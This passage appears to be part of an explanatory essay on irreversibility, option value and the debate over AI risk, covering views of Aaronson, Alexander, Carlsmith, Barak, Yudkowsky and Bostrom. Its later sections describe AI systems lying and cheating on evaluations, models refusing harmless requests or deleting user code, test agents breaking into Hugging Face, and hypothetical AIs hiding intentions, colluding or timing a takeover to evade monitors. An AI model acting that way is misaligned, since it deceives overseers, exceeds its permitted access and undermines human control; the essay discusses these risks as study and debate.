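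Novella is right that ruin shouldn't be treated as an infinite loss. If every option carries some chance of ruin, an infinite loss makes a one-in-ten chance look no worse than one in a trillion, so the principle can't help anyone choose. Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss avoids this problem and still justifies strict limits. Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that a few successful trials are poor evidence of safety from ruin. But they still count a long clean record as evidence, and think it is safe to scratch one's nose partly because the Earth has survived trillions of small disturbances.

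### When waiting is worth it

A loss can be permanent without ruining anyone. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed why an irreversible decision can be worth postponing. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates their model with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved. An owner who waits can find out before choosing, and so avoid being stuck with development if preservation turns out to be worth more.

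Suppose a town is thinking of draining a marsh to build houses. The project is equally likely to gain the town 100 or, if the marsh turns out to have been protecting other houses from floods, to lose it 80. Draining the marsh now is therefore worth 10 on average. A survey that takes a year and costs 5 would reveal which outcome to expect, and the town would drain the marsh only if it expected a gain. Waiting for the survey is therefore worth half of 100, minus 5, or 45 on average.

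It is easy to make the mistake of comparing 10 with nothing and forgetting about the survey. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain future benefits with their average in this way. He also stresses that the value of waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. The town prefers 45 to 10 even if it cares only about averages, so the gambler who had good reason to ignore Kelly would still want the survey. In this example, the survey is worth having if it is right more than about 61% of the time.

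If the town could restore the marsh in time, limiting the total loss from a bad outcome to 4, draining it now would be worth 48 on average, while waiting would still be worth 45. The town should then drain it and see what happens. Draining now is better whenever the loss would be less than 10, so the mistake doesn't have to be completely reversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree.

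Waiting is also pointless if the town won't learn anything from the survey, because it would face the same gamble a year later and would have spent 5. Waiting would then be worth 5 and acting 10, even though draining the marsh is permanent. Delay may also mean missing the opportunity. And money can be as hard to recover as the marsh if it was spent on equipment that can't readily be put to another use. The OECD, which advises the governments of mostly rich countries, gives the example of fishing fleets. A government may therefore have a reason to wait before paying for expensive protection it isn't sure it needs.

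A town that always does a reliable survey first will never drain the wrong marsh, but that clean record doesn't mean it waits too long. If mistakes cost only 4, though, a town should go ahead at once and expect to reverse about half of its projects. If it has had nothing to reverse after ten projects, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times, it has probably been too slow to act. Similarly, someone who has never returned a pair of shoes to a store with free returns may be taking too long to choose, but someone who has never regretted a tattoo probably isn't.

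## The dispute over taking risks with AI

In 2023 Aaronson argued against halting AI on the grounds that people can do great harm by trying too hard to prevent harm. The argument resembles the saying he had named 17 years earlier, but he didn't call it an Umeshism. Scott Alexander, Joe Carlsmith, Boaz Barak and Eliezer Yudkowsky have all written about the same question, also without using the term. They disagree about how much risk to accept and whether early mistakes will be small enough to learn from.

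### The exchange of 2023

Aaronson was spending a year at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, working on making its products safer. Many people had told him that the company was gambling with humanity's future, and he answered them that February in *Should GPT exist?* (GPT is the language model behind ChatGPT). A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT, and as far as he knew it had killed nobody. He suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until the harm reached, say, 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

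Aaronson's main example was nuclear power. The activists who fought it in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. In his view, they made reactors so expensive that the world burned more fossil fuel, which helped bring about the climate crisis. But some readers of the debate thought that the way electricity markets worked had done more than protest to stop reactors, and that reactors had a good safety record partly because governments regulated them heavily.

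Aaronson also defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He confessed that his own Faust parameter might be as high as 0.02.

Some readers mistook this for a forecast, so he gave a separate one in March, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* He estimated a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause this century was much higher than 2%. On balance, he favored going ahead "with extreme caution."

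The two figures measure different things, and someone could accept one and reject the other. A commenter on the February post thought that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom below 0.3. If that is right, a Faust parameter of 0.02 is a reason to stop. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 160 million lives, and most of the eight billion have never been asked how much risk they would accept for a theory of quantum gravity.

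Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among rationalists, replied in March 2023. He agreed about nuclear power and thought new technologies had been a great bet overall, even though some did harm. But he argued that developing a technology capable of destroying the world means staking everything, which Kelly betting never does, however good the odds. Someone who takes ten such gambles at even odds has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all.

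Readers objected that he had assumed the odds. At a 2% risk each time, the chance of surviving ten gambles is 82%, and it falls below half after 35. One reader added that anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the risk of a civilization-ending nuclear war at one in ten has little reason to base their decisions on AI.

Another objection was that AI research consists of many small bets, such as ChatGPT and the chess program Stockfish, and that developers can stake more after a success and less after a failure. Kelly's gambler adjusts his stakes in the same way, but this helps only if no single project can lose everything.

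Others replied that giving up AI is also risky, since AI might help with dangers such as climate change, and someone less careful might build it anyway. They were right that no option is free of risk, but a society that holds back for five years can usually change its mind, which it can't do after extinction.

### How Aaronson's view moved

Aaronson later became more worried. In *On being wrong about AI*, he concluded that he had placed the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change, when those who predicted that things would stay the same needed evidence too.

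By 2025 Aaronson was recommending *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it will kill everyone. In a post with the same title, Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he had thought such worries comically premature. Since then, AI systems had lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned they would.

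Aaronson still thought doom was less certain than the book claims. He doubted that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence in the way the book's argument requires, and suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that set out to cover the Earth in tiny machines. But he was fully convinced that governments should be more cautious, and in the comments he called for more regulation and safety research. He had already favored caution in 2023, so the main change was that he now wanted governments to insist on it.

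### Rising doses

ChatGPT's death toll of zero was weak evidence of safety. A clean record is weak evidence even when conditions stay the same, and with AI they change, because each new model can do more than the last. Alexander (2024), in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, compares this to a patient who takes increasing doses of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient then decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

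Alexander had in mind a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models somewhat bigger than any that existed then. Opponents said that people had worried about smaller models and been wrong each time. He replied that if someone warns that something might happen now and it happens later, the warning wasn't a failed prediction.

The strength of a warning affects how much credibility it should lose when no disaster follows, which he illustrates with the war in Ukraine. Suppose one theory gives each new shipment of Western weapons a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, another gives it no chance, and both seem equally likely at first. After three shipments without a nuclear strike, the first theory's probability has fallen only to 48.5%. If that theory had given each shipment a 50% chance, its probability would have fallen to 11%. By the same reasoning,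 people who said that an early chatbot would probably cause a disaster should lose credibility quickly, while those who gave it a 2% chance should lose very little.

Alexander limits the argument to dangers that become more likely as something increases, such as a drug's dose or a politician's age. It can't be used to defend someone who predicts before every election that the winner will abolish democracy, since the chance of that doesn't automatically rise with each election. A reader of the essay asked when the doctor should admit that the drug is harmless. No fixed number of doses settles this, because surviving 500 mg is strong evidence against the theory that 400 mg is fatal but hardly any evidence against the theory that 1,000 mg is.

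Doctors do raise doses in real drug trials, though. They start low and watch for nausea or abnormal blood tests, which usually appear at doses well below a lethal one. The story would be much less frightening if the patient had felt sick at 700 mg.

### First critical tries

People who worry about AI often say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try." Alignment is the work of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the first critical try as the first time that AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, safety would depend on what the systems choose to do, because people could no longer stop them.

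Carlsmith points out that a first critical try isn't always alarming. If a new bottle of water contains a deadly poison, the person who drinks it can't learn from the mistake, but the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes succeed at hard technical tasks on the first attempt. He argues that they landed on the moon by learning enough in similar situations where less was at stake. So the important claim is that nobody can learn enough this way with AI, and that claim needs its own argument.

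Carlsmith also thinks people may be able to avoid some critical tries altogether by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. Preventing a group of AIs from taking over is harder, because the best defense against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent system, and the two might cooperate. AIs could also take power without cooperating, if many of them each seized some at around the same time. Carlsmith thinks a slower version of this would be easier to prevent, since six months between escapes would give people time to recover from the first. But if people couldn't recover even then, the danger would be greater, because the AIs wouldn't need to act at around the same time.

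Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks there will be plenty of chances to learn. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for dividing history into a time before AI can kill everyone and a time after. He expects AI's abilities to grow continuously, with companies using each generation for longer and more important tasks. If alignment is failing, he thinks the harm should grow too, from leaked private data to serious accidents, long before AI could cause extinction.

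Barak doesn't think AI is safe by default. He accepts that if AI systems ran much of the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, they might cause an extinction. He also accepts that people might explain away the warnings. In that case, he wrote, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all."

Yudkowsky replied under the post that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. At some point people go from failures they can observe to one that "kills the observer," and what they learned from the first kind has to work on the second. The book's online supplement compares this to making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of a country. The people choosing him could first make him mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up. Barak answered that a better comparison would have many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and work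 up to mayor and then governor. He thought it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else.

One commenter described how a gradual change could still produce a sudden failure. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the chance reaches 23%. It looks harmless for 22 days. A company that tricked it into overestimating its chances by five points would expose it on day 18, when its real chance of success was 18%. But if the AI were waiting for 99%, the same trick would expose it only when its real chance was 94%.

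Barak objected that this assumes a single AI that cares only about taking over. With many copies and several companies, some AIs would act too early and people would catch them. That is a good reply if the AIs make different mistakes, but copies of one model may all make the same calculation, so a thousand copies don't give people a thousand independent chances to see the problem.

Yudkowsky set out his side at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of its examples is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA designed so that engineers could repair its software by radio after it landed. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, they sent an update to protect its failing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the engineers could no longer send a correction,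 and NASA never regained contact.

NASA tested the Mars Observer before launch but lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had leaked through a valve during 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that engineers who understood the physics far better than anyone understands AI still couldn't reproduce those months on the ground. He adds that an intelligent system, unlike a space probe, can tell when it is safe to misbehave, so testing it when little is at stake is like lending someone ten dollars to learn whether to trust them with a billion.

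Yudkowsky is right that surviving many small failures doesn't make a project repeatable, but Carlsmith had already allowed for that. Both take examples from spaceflight, where some first attempts worked and others didn't. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the disagreement is about how much the lessons from weaker AIs will carry over to stronger ones. They will to some extent, but the essay doesn't show how far.

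Another commenter, in Barak's thread, proposed that before building more powerful models, companies should get their existing ones to almost never lie in their written reasoning, delete a user's code or refuse a harmless request. The standard is demanding, but a company that can't meet it has little basis for promising to control models that are harder to control. But someone else pointed out that developers who try to drive failures to zero may mistake a falling failure rate for progress. A clean record could mean that they fixed the problem or that they trained their models to hide it.

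### The July 2026 break-in

An incident in July 2026 gave both sides some evidence. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Barak had predicted this kind of failure, one that was serious and visible and that people could still investigate. It also partly fits his argument in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that the misalignment of current models is "bounded," meaning that when they fail, they misunderstand the task or pursue it in unacceptable ways, but don't secretly pursue some unrelated long-term goal. Agents that hack a real company during a test of their hacking are still, in a sense, working on the test.

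Barak argues that as long as misalignment stays bounded, models with different instructions won't collude, so one can monitor another. He admits that scheming could still emerge as models become more capable, and wants developers to look for it throughout training, starting before a model is good at hiding it.

If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the break-in can't resolve much of the dispute, because these agents weren't able to take over the world and a more capable group might have waited. What OpenAI learns about containing them may not apply to systems that could take over.

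A warning is useful only if people act on it. Some commenters on Barak's post had complained that companies patch individual failures without fixing the cause. If OpenAI only stops its agents from repeating this particular attack, the break-in will be one of the missed shots Barak described.

### The cost of delay

The case for waiting looks weaker if you count the people who will die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, counts them and considers only the interests of people already alive. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

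His simplest model compares never building superintelligence with building it at once. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it. If superintelligence goes well and cures aging, they might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, and so live for about 1,400 years on average. Building it then gives people more expected years of life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years.

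This result is much less startling given that people can also build the AI later. In Bostrom's fuller models, the risk falls as safety research advances, but people die during the wait. For a simplified version, suppose people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5% of them die each year, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% today. Waiting a year is then worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 18%. If research removes 15% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is two or three years, after which people should accept the remaining risk of 12–14%.

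Bostrom also considers how much people value distant years, how much better life might become, and whether the worst-off should count for more. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach the new capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Any such result depends on how people use the time. Barak thinks the best reason for a pause is that safety research could catch up, but he doubts that governments would automatically use the time well, given how slowly they have responded to climate change. Countries might also race to do research as close as possible to the pause's limit, while companies fought for market share before it ended. If the risk in the example fell by only 5% a year, from 20% to 19% in the first year, even a one-year delay would do more harm than good.

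The main criticism of the model is that it leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a delay of a few years would do them very little harm. Bostrom deliberately sets their interests aside, but he made the opposite case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that if future lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.
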